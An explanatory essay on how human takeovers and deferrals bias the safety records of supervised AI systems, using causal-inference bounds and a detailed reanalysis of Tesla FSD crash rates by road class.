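# How human takeovers distort the safety records of semi-autonomous AI

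## How can a handoff make an AI's safety record look better than it is?

Many AI systems do risky work in supervised operation, which means that a person has the job of watching the AI and stepping in. Drivers watch over cars that steer themselves, doctors review treatments that software recommends, and programmers monitor coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software by themselves. The resulting safety record, in crashes per mile or errors per case, reflects the work of both the AI and the human, but people often read it as a record of the AI alone. It can differ a good deal from the record the AI would have without the human, because the human tends to step in where the AI seems most likely to fail.

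A driver might let a car steer itself for an hour, along a highway and then through a town. Near the end, the car slows down at a junction where five roads meet and begins to drift towards the wrong one. The driver takes the wheel, steers through the junction and switches the system back on. The log shows an hour of automated driving, a few seconds of manual driving and no incident. Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of such cars for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, and one described junctions where his Tesla seemed to be "committing to the wrong road" and he would usually take over. The log of such a trip is accurate, but it is poor evidence of what the car would do with nobody at the wheel, because the driver handled the hardest part.

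### Levels of automation and kinds of takeover

Driving automation comes in numbered levels. At Level 2, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car controls steering and speed together while the driver stays fully attentive and responsible. At Level 4, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver. A Level 2 car therefore always runs under supervision. A car intended for Level 4 also runs under supervision while its makers test it with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary.

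A handoff is any transfer of a case from the AI to a human. A takeover is a handoff in which the human assumes control while the AI is at work, as in the junction example. In writing about driving, the term "disengagement" is also used when either the driver or the system switches off automated driving.

People take over for different reasons. Some takeovers prevent a collision. Another of Perry and Ammari's drivers pulled his car away from a concrete barrier in a construction zone where the painted line ran underneath it. Others are precautions. Brad Templeton, in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021), explains that companies tell their safety drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and that a simulation may later show that the car would have coped. Some takeovers are for convenience or out of courtesy. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for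 *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, and the reasons they heard included being in a hurry, wanting to enjoy driving, and being embarrassed by how the car was behaving in front of other road users. Sometimes the system itself hands back control, because it has lost the lane markings or its sensors indicate that the driver is not paying attention. One of Perry and Ammari's drivers described her car's behavior at construction sites as "nope, your turn". A few takeovers are accidental, as when a foot brushes the brake pedal.

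These kinds of takeover reveal different things about the AI, but a log that records only when the AI was switched off does not distinguish them. Humans started an average of 86 percent of the disengagements in California's official reports for 2022 and 2023, some of them out of caution, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). Interventions by ordinary Tesla customers were even harder to interpret. Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) concluded that there was no way to tell which of them were necessary.

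### Three routes to a clean record

A handoff can make an AI's safety record look better than it is in three ways. People may never give the AI the hard cases. They may give it a hard case but take over before it causes harm. Or harm may occur after the takeover, and someone then attributes it to the human. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Route | Driving | Medicine | Software agents |
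|---|---|---|---|
| People keep hard cases from the AI | A driver switches the system off before entering a crowded street | A hospital uses an AI for routine patients and leaves the complicated ones to specialists | A company gives its chatbot password resets and leaves disputes to staff |
| People rescue the AI | A driver brakes before the car reaches a stopped truck | A doctor corrects a wrong dose before the patient receives it | A programmer halts an agent that is about to delete a database |
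| Someone books the harm to the human | A car crashes a second after the driver grabs the wheel, and the report lists manual driving | A surgeon abandons a robot mid-operation, and the hospital files the complication under open surgery | A chatbot muddles a refund, an employee finishes it, and the complaint lands in the employee's file |

People can keep hard cases from the AI without any emergency, often leaving no trace in the log. Drivers do this when they switch the system on in easier conditions and handle the harder driving themselves. Several drivers in Perry and Ammari's study were comfortable using automation on familiar highway commutes, while one avoided it along a boardwalk full of tourists crossing the street. Customer service has a similar division of labor. An industry source quoted in Communications of the ACM said AI does "the easy stuff" well in contact centers, listing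 password resets, balance checks and appointments.

The worse the AI would have done with the cases it never received, the more this inflates its record. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) provides an estimate for one medical system. It compared an AI's recommendations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with what the original clinicians had prescribed, using "policy value", an estimate of how well patients do under a given way of choosing treatments. The AI scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians overall but 1.43 points lower in complex cases, defined as those with wide variation in the viable treatments. The AI may not really be worse than the clinicians in complex cases, since the 95 percent interval runs from −4.21 to 1.83. Its drop relative to the other cases, 4.83 points, is better established.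 A hospital that consulted this AI only about its simpler patients would see the AI's advantage but not this drop.

The AI can also choose which cases to hand over. In a deferral, it passes a case to a human by a rule, usually because its confidence falls below a threshold. Nobody has to suspect trouble in advance, but if low confidence goes with difficulty, the effect on the record is much the same, because the AI is judged on the cases it found easy.

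Rescue happens later, after the AI has started handling a difficult case. A record that counts only kept cases, the ones the AI handled to the end without a takeover, drops a case just as it starts to go wrong. A record of crashes over all miles includes the case, but not the crash that might have followed. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and reviewed the video and signals of 749 that looked safety-critical. In 43 percent of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video but absent, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. A crash count includes none of this if the driver brakes in time. Some of the 749 cases would probably not have ended in a crash even without a takeover, because the car would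 have braked late by itself or the other vehicle would have moved, but the takeover prevents anyone from observing how many.

Third, a handoff can make an AI's record look better when crashes are assigned to whoever had control at the moment of impact. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. They looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the one in front. In 78.5 percent of them, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement was below the lowest in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off. The most dangerous moment therefore usually falls in the part of the log marked as manual driving, even though the approach began under automation, so this rule will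 tend to assign crashes to the human.

Surgical trials face the same choice, and some make the opposite one. In *Robotic surgery in gastrointestinal cancers*, surgeons had to switch from the robot to open surgery in 3 of 65 operations. The main analysis still counted those patients in the robotic group, so any bad outcome after the switch would count against robotic surgery. A surgeon controls such a robot, so the study doesn't test an AI, but the same counting rule can be applied to AI handoffs.

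### Selection bias, confounding and misclassification

Statisticians call these problems selection bias and confounding, and the two have different remedies. Selection bias arises when whatever decides which cases enter a record is connected with how they turn out, so the record is an unrepresentative sample of the cases one wants to know about. Confounding arises in comparisons when another factor influences both who handles a case and how it ends, so that the factor's effect looks like the handler's.

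Selection by use causes confounding when someone compares the AI's crash rate with that of human drivers, because the difficulty of the road affects both who is driving and the chance of a crash. If someone instead applies the AI's rate on easy roads to all roads, with no human comparison, drivers' habit of using the AI on easy roads causes selection bias. Rescue causes selection bias in the cases that stay in the AI's record, because a driver's decision to take over depends on how the AI was doing. Recording the AI's harm as the human's is misclassification, because the data include the harm but attribute it to the wrong driver.

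Comparing highway miles only with other highway miles removes some of the confounding, but it doesn't account for crashes that drivers prevent by taking over, since drivers do this on highways too. A stricter rule for attributing crashes corrects the misclassification, but it can't add the prevented crashes to the record either.

### The mirror effect on the human record

When an AI hands hard cases to humans, those cases count toward the humans' record instead of its own. Suppose that an AI and a group of people are equally good at a task, and each causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 easy cases and 20 of every 1,000 hard ones. There are 10,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard cases. The AI handles 9,000 of the easy cases and 100 of the hard ones, and causes 9 + 2 = 11 harms in 9,100 cases, or about 1.2 per 1,000. The people handle the remaining 1,000 easy and 900 hard cases, and cause 1 + 18 = 19 harms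 in 1,900 cases, or 10 per 1,000. The AI looks about eight times as safe as the people, even though they are equally good. Using the human rate as the benchmark exaggerates the AI's relative safety in two ways, because the sorting of cases lowers the AI's rate and also raises the human rate.

Contact centers already see a similar distortion in their staff's working times. According to ICMI, a trade body for the industry, automation takes the easy calls and leaves staff with those too complex for it to resolve, and average handling time is rising where companies have deployed AI successfully. A manager who compared this year's minutes per call with last year's would conclude that the staff had become slower.

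*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that an AI tagged 56.7 percent of breast-cancer screening examinations as normal, and that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the rest. Part of the difference may arise because radiologists read faster after seeing the tag. But if the hospital let the AI clear the tagged examinations without a radiologist, a scenario the researchers modeled, radiologists would be left with the examinations that take longer to read, and their average time per examination would rise without any change in their skill.

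### Takeovers that hide no failure, and takeovers that cause harm

A takeover doesn't necessarily conceal a crash. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) examined 739 takeovers by 16 drivers of cars with Super Cruise or Autopilot, the Level 2 systems of Cadillac and Tesla. After 467 takeovers, nearly two thirds, the car continued with little change of speed or direction. Where the researchers had location data, the car left the highway within a minute of the takeover in about 40 percent of cases. Even drivers who braked hard were often slowing for an exit. The sample is small and all male, but it is enough to show that a takeover is not by definition a failure. Counting every takeover as a failure would therefore make the AI look less safe than it is, although ignoring takeovers risks making it look safer.

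When a human takes over before a highway exit, the human drives the ramp and the streets beyond it. This helps keep harder driving out of the AI's record, even when the takeover hides no failure on the highway.

A takeover can also cause the harm. On October 19, 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour through Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The safety driver took control and steered right, into the path of a motorcyclist who had just pulled out to overtake. The motorcyclist went to the hospital. Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) describes the driver as acting "out of an abundance of caution" and lists the car's mode as "Conventional Mode", which attributes the crash to the human. That may be correct here, though the case resembles a typical example of a record shifting harm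 onto the human. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports a simulation in which the system, left alone, would have slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. Waymo was testing its own product and had an interest in that result. If the simulation is right, the car and driver together did worse than the car would have done alone, and a record that attributed this crash to the AI would make it look more dangerous than it is.

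Handoffs can also cause less dramatic harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that showed clinicians only some of its predictions and left them to judge the other cases alone. This reduced the harm from clinicians trusting the AI too readily, but it increased false negatives, where clinicians missed conditions that were present. The clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 when they had no AI. Some errors that follow a handoff may therefore be caused by it, and would not have occurred if either the AI or the human had done the whole job.

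A supervised record makes an AI look safer than it is if human takeovers prevent more harm than they cause, and less safe if they cause more. The common expectation that takeovers mostly prevent harm is reasonable when an attentive driver supervises an immature system, but becomes less so as the system improves. Confirming it for a particular AI requires evidence of what would have happened if humans had not taken over.

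## What does a supervised record measure, and how far off can it be?

A safety claim about a supervised AI can refer to any of four rates. The kept-case rate counts harm only in cases the AI handled to the end. The team rate also includes harm after takeovers. The unaided rate is the harm the AI would cause in the same cases if nobody took over. The human-only rate is the harm people cause when they do the work without the AI.

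Someone deciding whether to allow, buy or insure an AI together with its supervisor needs the team rate, while a company that wants to remove the supervisor needs the unaided rate. Both also need the human-only rate in similar cases to tell whether their arrangement improves on ordinary practice. The kept-case rate helps engineers find failures that supervisors missed, but it doesn't answer any of these questions by itself.

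Even within one trial, the effect of giving a human an AI tool can differ from the effect of letting the tool decide alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released people on their signature or demanded cash bail. A risk-assessment tool produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random subset and always made the decision. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following it in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, with more unnecessary demands for cash. The judge's results with the tool would not, by themselves, have shown this.

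### Potential outcomes

In statistical terms, each case has two potential outcomes, one if the AI continues and another if a human takes over, but only one of them happens. When a driver takes the wheel at a confusing junction and gets through safely, nobody learns what the car would have done. Statisticians call this missing outcome the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies the potential outcomes framework to deferral.

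Let *h* be the share of cases that humans take over, *a* the harm rate in kept cases, and *b* the harm rate after takeovers. Let *c* be the harm rate that the cases with takeovers would have had if the AI had continued. Then:

team rate = (1 − *h*)*a* + *hb*

unaided rate = (1 − *h*)*a* + *hc*

The first term is the same in both formulas because the AI finished the kept cases, and their outcomes are on record. This assumes that the supervisor's presence did not affect those outcomes. The team rate minus the unaided rate is *h*(*b* − *c*), so takeovers reduce harm if *b* is smaller than *c* and increase it if *b* is larger.

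A complete driving log contains *h*, *a* and *b*, but it can't contain *c*. We know only that *c* is a proportion, so it lies between 0 and 1. The unaided rate therefore lies between (1 − *h*)*a*, if the AI would have avoided harm in every case that humans took over, and (1 − *h*)*a* + *h*, if it would have caused harm in all of them.

Labeling social media posts is easier to evaluate than driving, because a program can label a post even when a human makes the final decision, and researchers can then check both answers. Palomba and colleagues did this with existing datasets. On hate speech, when a system passed about a tenth of the posts to a human, the human was right on those posts about 30 percentage points more often than the program. The accuracy of the whole system rose by only about 3 points, since the gain applied to a tenth of the posts. This is the same arithmetic as *h*(*b* − *c*),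 so a small change in an overall rate can come from a large effect in the cases handed to a human.

In another of their datasets, on classifying galaxy images, the program was generally better than the human. Passing more than about 30 percent of the images to the human made the answers on those images less accurate. A car can't supply both the program's and the human's answers to the same situation, because the scene a second later depends on who was steering.

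### A million trips

Suppose a fleet of supervised cars makes a million trips, and drivers take over once each on 10,000 of them. There are 5 crashes on the trips without a takeover and 20 after takeovers. In this invented example, the crash rate is 1 in 198,000 for trips without a takeover and 1 in 500 for trips with one.

The company could report 5 crashes per million trips under automation. The team rate is 25 per million. The share of trips with a takeover, *h*, is 1 percent, and the crash rate after takeovers, *b*, is 0.2 percent. The unaided rate depends on *c*:

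| Crash rate if the AI had continued (*c*) | Crashes on the 10,000 trips | Unaided rate per million trips | Net effect of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 more crashes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15 | 10 more crashes |
| 0.2% | 20 | 25 | None |
| 1% | 100 | 105 | 80 fewer crashes |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,005 | 9,980 fewer crashes |

The log is consistent with *c* being either 1 percent or 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, the crash rate of the AI alone would be about four times the team's and 21 times the company's figure. At 0.1 percent, the AI would be safer without the drivers, because their takeovers cause more crashes than they prevent.

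In this example, crashes are about 400 times as frequent after takeovers as on the other trips. Drivers tend to take over when a trip has already become dangerous, so this difference doesn't show that they handled the takeovers badly. The fair comparison for *b* is with *c*, which describes the same trips.

There is also no typical value of *c* to use, because it depends on which takeovers are counted. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers for their main analysis. They excluded unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light that the system couldn't handle. If a driver takes over to leave a highway, the car would probably have continued safely past the exit, so *c* is close to zero for such takeovers. If the driver takes over to stop at a red light, the car might have driven through it. A company that stops counting planned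 exits as takeovers will lower *h* and raise *c*, even though its AI has not changed.

### Why more miles don't settle the question

More driving reduces the sampling uncertainty in these rates, but not the uncertainty caused by takeovers. With 25 crashes in a million trips, the 95 percent confidence interval for the team rate runs from about 16 to 37 per million. After 100 million trips at the same rates, it would run from about 24 to 26. The bounds on the unaided rate would still be 5 and 10,005 per million, because the additional trips would include 990,000 more takeovers, and we wouldn't know what would have happened without them.

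Economists call this an identification problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines such a problem as one that persists however large the sample becomes, and gives missing outcomes as a simple example. Similarly, if most people refuse to answer an opinion poll, polling more people at the same response rate also produces more refusals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) concludes that only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the missing cases, can help.

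Treating 5 crashes per million as the AI's own rate assumes that the trips with takeovers would have gone about as well as the others if the AI had continued. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It is a poor assumption about drivers whose job is to step in when something looks wrong, though it would be reasonable if they took over at random.

Weaker assumptions are easier to defend but leave a wider range. If takeovers do no net harm, *c* is at least 0.2 percent and the unaided rate is at least 25 per million, so the AI alone can do no better than the team. If we also assume that the AI would have crashed on no more than 5 percent of the trips with takeovers, its unaided rate is at most 505 per million. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

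Some statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be worth reporting. Manski recounts that William Cochran helped propose a worst-case calculation for survey non-response in 1954, but later played it down because its errors were too large to be useful. The complaint is understandable for a range of 5 to 10,005, but the width comes from *h*, which is smaller in some records. Suppose the example record contained 45 takeovers instead of 10,000, and a regulator would accept 50 crashes per million trips. Leaving aside statistical error, the record could then meet that standard without any assumption about *c*. As a rule, a supervised record can establish by itself that the AI is safe alone only when takeovers are about as rare as the harm one is willing to accept.

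Current consumer cars may be far from this. Wang and Zhou's takeovers came from 2,585 drives, averaging more than six per drive, although their dataset leaves out drives without a takeover. If every trip in a record included a takeover, *h* would be 1 and the unaided rate could be anything from zero to a crash on every trip.

Bounds can still be informative in other settings. Ben-Michael and colleagues never let their tool decide a case, and they could not observe how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on their signature. But they knew what the tool would have recommended in every case, and its accuracy could differ from the judge's only where the two disagreed. When the judge did not see the recommendation, they disagreed in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. The bounds were therefore narrow enough to show that the tool did worse than the judge.

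For driving, data on how the AI would have performed without a human takeover usually comes from counterfactual simulation, as in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), or from studies designed to measure the AI in the cases where humans take over.

### What a falling takeover rate can mean

Crashes are rare, so they provide little data for judging an AI. Takeovers are more common, but their rate depends on the supervisors as well as the AI. If takeovers fall from 10,000 to 5,000 per million trips, the AI may have improved, or its supervisors may be noticing fewer problems.

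Suppose *c* was 1 percent before the change. If the AI has learned to handle half of the difficult trips safely, the unaided rate falls from 105 to 55 and the team rate from 25 to 15. If the AI is the same but drivers now miss half of the takeovers they used to make, the unaided rate stays at 105. The missed trips add 50 crashes to the kept cases, and the team rate rises to 65.

Over a million trips, the crash count would show whether the AI had improved or the drivers had become careless. In a test fleet that made only 10,000 trips, takeovers would fall from 100 to 50 either way. The expected number of crashes would be 0.15 if the AI had improved and 0.65 if the drivers had become careless, so there would probably be none in either case. Small fleets have the most reason to rely on takeover rates because they have so few crashes to count, but that also makes it hardest for them to find out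 what a change in those rates means.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue for this reason that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. Drivers sometimes intervene needlessly, and sometimes they miss a danger that, by luck, causes no harm. How often they make these errors changes as the AI improves, because they probably become less aware of the situation and more willing to trust the car. Zhao and colleagues also warn that using the rate to measure safety gives companies an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety.

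They also object to extending a downward trend into the future, because the trend describes earlier versions of the software and the latest version may be worse. A statistical forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.

A month-long study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found evidence that supervisors become less attentive as they get used to partial automation. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, ten drivers of a Volvo with Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

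A later trial of Pilot Assist, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, divided 29 drivers into three groups. In two groups, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with the system were higher in the second two weeks than in the first two, while the third group was often distracted throughout. Reminders to pay attention may not solve this. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many Tesla drivers soon learned when the car's reminders would come. The samples are small, and the results concern attention, not missed takeovers. But they make it risky to assume that a fleet's drivers stay as vigilant as they were at the start.

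### Is the team rate the right measure?

A defender of the team rate can reply that the public doesn't need to know *c*. As long as supervision lasts, other road users encounter the car and its driver together, and a pedestrian's injuries are the same whoever had control. The team rate includes those injuries however the company assigns blame. It doesn't require simulating or guessing what would have happened without a takeover, so more trips make it more accurate. A regulator can compare it with the human-only rate on similar roads and decide whether supervised use should continue.

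This argument is correct for that decision. It would hold even if *c* were 100 percent, because an AI that can't manage alone may still be safe with a human supervising it. Driving lessons can be safe even though the learner isn't ready to drive without the instructor.

The argument fails if the supervision changes. A team rate of 25 is compatible with an unaided rate of 15 or 105, so it can't be used to predict what will happen without the driver. It may not even apply to a different driver. A company that measures the rate with trained employees whose job is to watch the road has not measured it for customers who have owned the car for a month.

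The team rate can also rise while the AI improves. Suppose again that *c* is 1 percent, so the AI would cause 100 crashes on the trips with takeovers, of which the drivers prevent 80. An update reduces the 100 to 50, but the drivers relax and prevent only 20 of those. The unaided rate falls from 105 to 55, and the team rate rises from 25 to 35. The public is right to object to this update because its risk has risen, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude that the software had become worse.

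A good team rate doesn't show that the supervisor is helping, either. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger et al., 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which combinations of humans and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. Berger and colleagues consider the meta-analysis's conclusion too pessimistic, but its finding is a reason to take the table's row with *c* at 0.1 percent seriously. In that case, a cautious regulator who kept the drivers in the cars because the team's record was good would accept 10 extra crashes per million trips.

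Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, criticizes a similar substitution in economics. When researchers can't credibly estimate the quantity that a policy depends on, they often estimate a different one instead, and so "sacrifice relevance for certitude". A company would be doing the same if it cited its team rate to justify removing its drivers.

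## How much of a good record comes from people using the AI when driving is easy?

Selection by use, drivers' habit of saving an AI for easier conditions, is best documented for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a Level 2 system that can also change lanes and handle junctions. In Tesla's figures for 2025, cars using FSD had 61 percent fewer serious crashes per mile than comparable Teslas that people drove themselves. The types of road people used FSD on explain about a fifth of that advantage. Weather, traffic and differences between drivers may explain more, but we can't tell how much from Tesla's data.

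### Tesla's claims and the European vote

In November 2025, Tesla advertised "7x fewer major collisions" and "5x fewer off-highway collisions" with FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the automotive-safety engineer Philip Koopman called Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and listed more than a dozen problems with it. Elon Musk and other Tesla executives have also claimed that FSD is up to 10 times safer than a human driver. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Reuters investigation found that this figure compared Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with all US crashes, including minor ones. That mistake inflates the result regardless of where people use FSD.

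The claims matter in Europe, where Tesla wants EU-wide approval. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries have followed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had reported that an EU-wide vote was likely in October, but it didn't happen. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the committee of member states planned only a 25-minute discussion for its October 6 meeting. A day later, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported that Germany's transport minister wanted fast approval.

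The committee then moved its next meeting from December 1 to December 15. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). No vote had taken place by early December. By then, Tesla had renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The European Commission wanted safety changes before approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

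### Crash rates by type of road

The most detailed evidence is Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard the company prepared for European regulators. Its main crash comparison covers North America from January to October 2025. Customers drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD and 25 billion miles manually in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, and Tesla counts it under FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

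Tesla divides roads into four classes. Highways have limited access and no pedestrians, arterials are other main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within towns, and local access roads are mostly residential. The last row of the table combines Tesla's counts for all four.

| Road class | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Ratio of FSD to manual |
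|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45.7% | 63.1% | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 33.0% | 22.1% | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 11.3% | 4.3% | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.507 | 0.200 | 0.39 |

FSD has a lower crash rate than manual drivers in all four road classes, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But in three of the classes, its advantage is smaller than it is over all roads together. This is because FSD does much more of its driving on highways than manual drivers do, and highways are the safest roads for manual drivers, with about a fifth of the crash rate of local access roads.

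### Direct standardization

Direct standardization removes the effect of the road mix. It estimates what FSD's crash rate would be if people used it on the same mix of roads as they drive manually, assuming that its rate in each class stayed the same. If *w* is a class's share of manual miles and *r* is FSD's crash rate in that class, the standardized rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over the four classes:

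(0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) = 0.262

The rate of 0.262 is 52 percent of the manual rate of 0.507, so FSD's advantage falls from 61 percent to 48 percent. The gap between manual driving and FSD shrinks from 0.307 to 0.245 major collisions per million miles, so the road mix accounts for about a fifth of the original gap.

If manual drivers instead drove on FSD's mix of roads, their rate would be 0.394 and the ratio would be 0.51. The result is similar for minor collisions, which are impacts above a set severity that don't set off a restraint. Their ratio is 0.39 before standardization and 0.48 after.

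The adjustment has to use current mileage, because driving habits change. Highways made up 73 percent of FSD miles in early 2024 and 62 percent in October 2025. The overall crash rate could rise even if FSD became safer on every type of road, because people were using it more in towns.

The weak point is the assumption that FSD's rates would stay the same. Suppose drivers now use FSD on quiet residential streets and switch it off near schools. If they started using it on all local roads, its rate of 0.597 might change, because its present record doesn't include the streets near schools.

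### What a road class can hide

Standardization corrects only for differences between the classes. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, such as construction zones and turns across oncoming traffic. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates. Tesla's manual also gives a reason to think that weather matters, because it warns that rain, snow, fog and direct sun "can significantly degrade performance". A driver who heeds that warning will do more of the bad-weather driving by hand.

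In Tesla's figures, the effect of standardization depends on the choice of classes. If we merge the three non-highway classes into one, as Tesla's November report did, standardization raises the ratio from 0.39 to 0.47. If we keep all four classes, it raises the ratio to 0.52. The two-class split therefore missed a good deal of selection by use within non-highway roads. Dividing the classes further, by weather or traffic, might or might not raise the ratio again.

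Suppose that difficult conditions make up 20 percent of manual highway miles but only 10 percent of FSD's, and that they triple the risk of a crash whoever is driving. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD would then make its crash rate 0.86 times the manual rate, even if FSD had no effect on safety. The observed ratio on highways is 0.55. Adjusting for drivers' choices would raise it to 0.64, and FSD would still look clearly better.

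Selection would have to be much stronger to explain the whole advantage. Difficult conditions could explain it if, for example, they were five times as dangerous and made up 30 percent of manual highway miles but only 5 percent of FSD's. That seems unlikely for rain or darkness alone. It is more plausible if "difficult" covers everything that makes a driver uneasy about letting the car steer, because drivers can see many hazards that don't appear in any road database.

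Some selection may also make FSD's record look worse. Koopman mentions anecdotes of drunk people using it to get home, and tired drivers may do the same. If they would otherwise have driven manually, their use of FSD raises its crash rate and lowers the manual one.

### Koopman's objections and Tesla's replies

Koopman wrote before Tesla published crash rates for four road classes, and his objections apply with different force to the two sets of figures.

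Tesla's headline claims compared FSD with the average American vehicle, which is over 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Someone deciding whether to switch FSD on needs a comparison with the same kind of car when FSD is off. Koopman calculates that this comparison reduces the improvement in Tesla's highway figures from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. An improvement of 1.8 times is the same as a ratio of about 0.55, which matches the later dashboard's figure for highways.

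Tesla largely agrees about which comparison is better. It calls the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid", because all the cars belong to the same fleet and report crashes in the same way. It defends the national average as additional context and admits that government data follow different rules for counting crashes. The national figure also depends on Tesla's own data. Government sources didn't provide a comparable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla applied the split from its manually driven cars.

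The dashboard includes a group of older Teslas without active safety features, which Tesla regards as the closest match to the average vehicle on the road. These cars had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.51 for newer Teslas driven manually and 0.20 for those using FSD. About 69 percent of the drop from 1.18 to 0.20 therefore comes from the difference between older and newer cars when people drive both manually. The road mix accounts for another 6 percent, leaving 25 percent that could be due to FSD. Tesla's comparison with old cars would be reasonable for estimating the effect of replacing an old car with a new Tesla, but most of that benefit would come without FSD.

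| Comparison group, all driven manually | Adjustment for road type | Ratio of FSD's major-collision rate to the group's |
|---|---|---|
| Older Teslas, North America | None | 0.17 |
| Newer Teslas, North America | None | 0.39 |
| Newer Teslas, North America | Two classes | 0.47 |
| Newer Teslas, North America | Four classes | 0.52 |
| Newer Teslas, Europe | Four classes | 0.86 |

The last row uses European road shares and crash rates from the same dashboard. On highways alone, FSD's American crash rate equals that of European manual drivers. This comparison is probably unfair to FSD, because its record comes from American roads, where manually driven Teslas also crash more often. But it means a European regulator can't assume a 48 percent reduction in North America would carry over. In a letter to ministers, ETSC urged countries to wait for real-world evidence from Dutch roads before recognizing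 the approval.

Koopman also argues that people who use FSD may be older, richer and more careful than those who don't, or may live where the roads are better. He divides the 6.4 billion miles Tesla claimed for FSD at the time by about 2.9 million equipped US vehicles and gets only about 2,200 miles per vehicle, so many owners must use it for little or none of their driving.

Tesla's reply that all the cars come from one fleet doesn't fully answer this, because drivers within a fleet can differ. The FSD group in Tesla's preferred crash comparison also includes only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer and cameras, while the manual group covers Teslas with active safety features more generally. The two groups may therefore still differ in vehicle age.

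Tesla made a fairer comparison in a separate study of lane changes, which included only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD. It counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99 percent lower rate with FSD. Differences between owners are unlikely to explain so large a gap, but part of it could come from how owners chose which lane changes to make themselves. They may have made the tight merges and sudden swerves manually. Over all highway driving, the reduction in minor collisions was 52 percent.

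Koopman complains that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that would have reported them. "Same fleet, same sensors" is a stronger reply to this complaint, because the missing data would distort a comparison with national statistics but should mostly cancel out between two groups of Teslas, unless such crashes are more common in one group.

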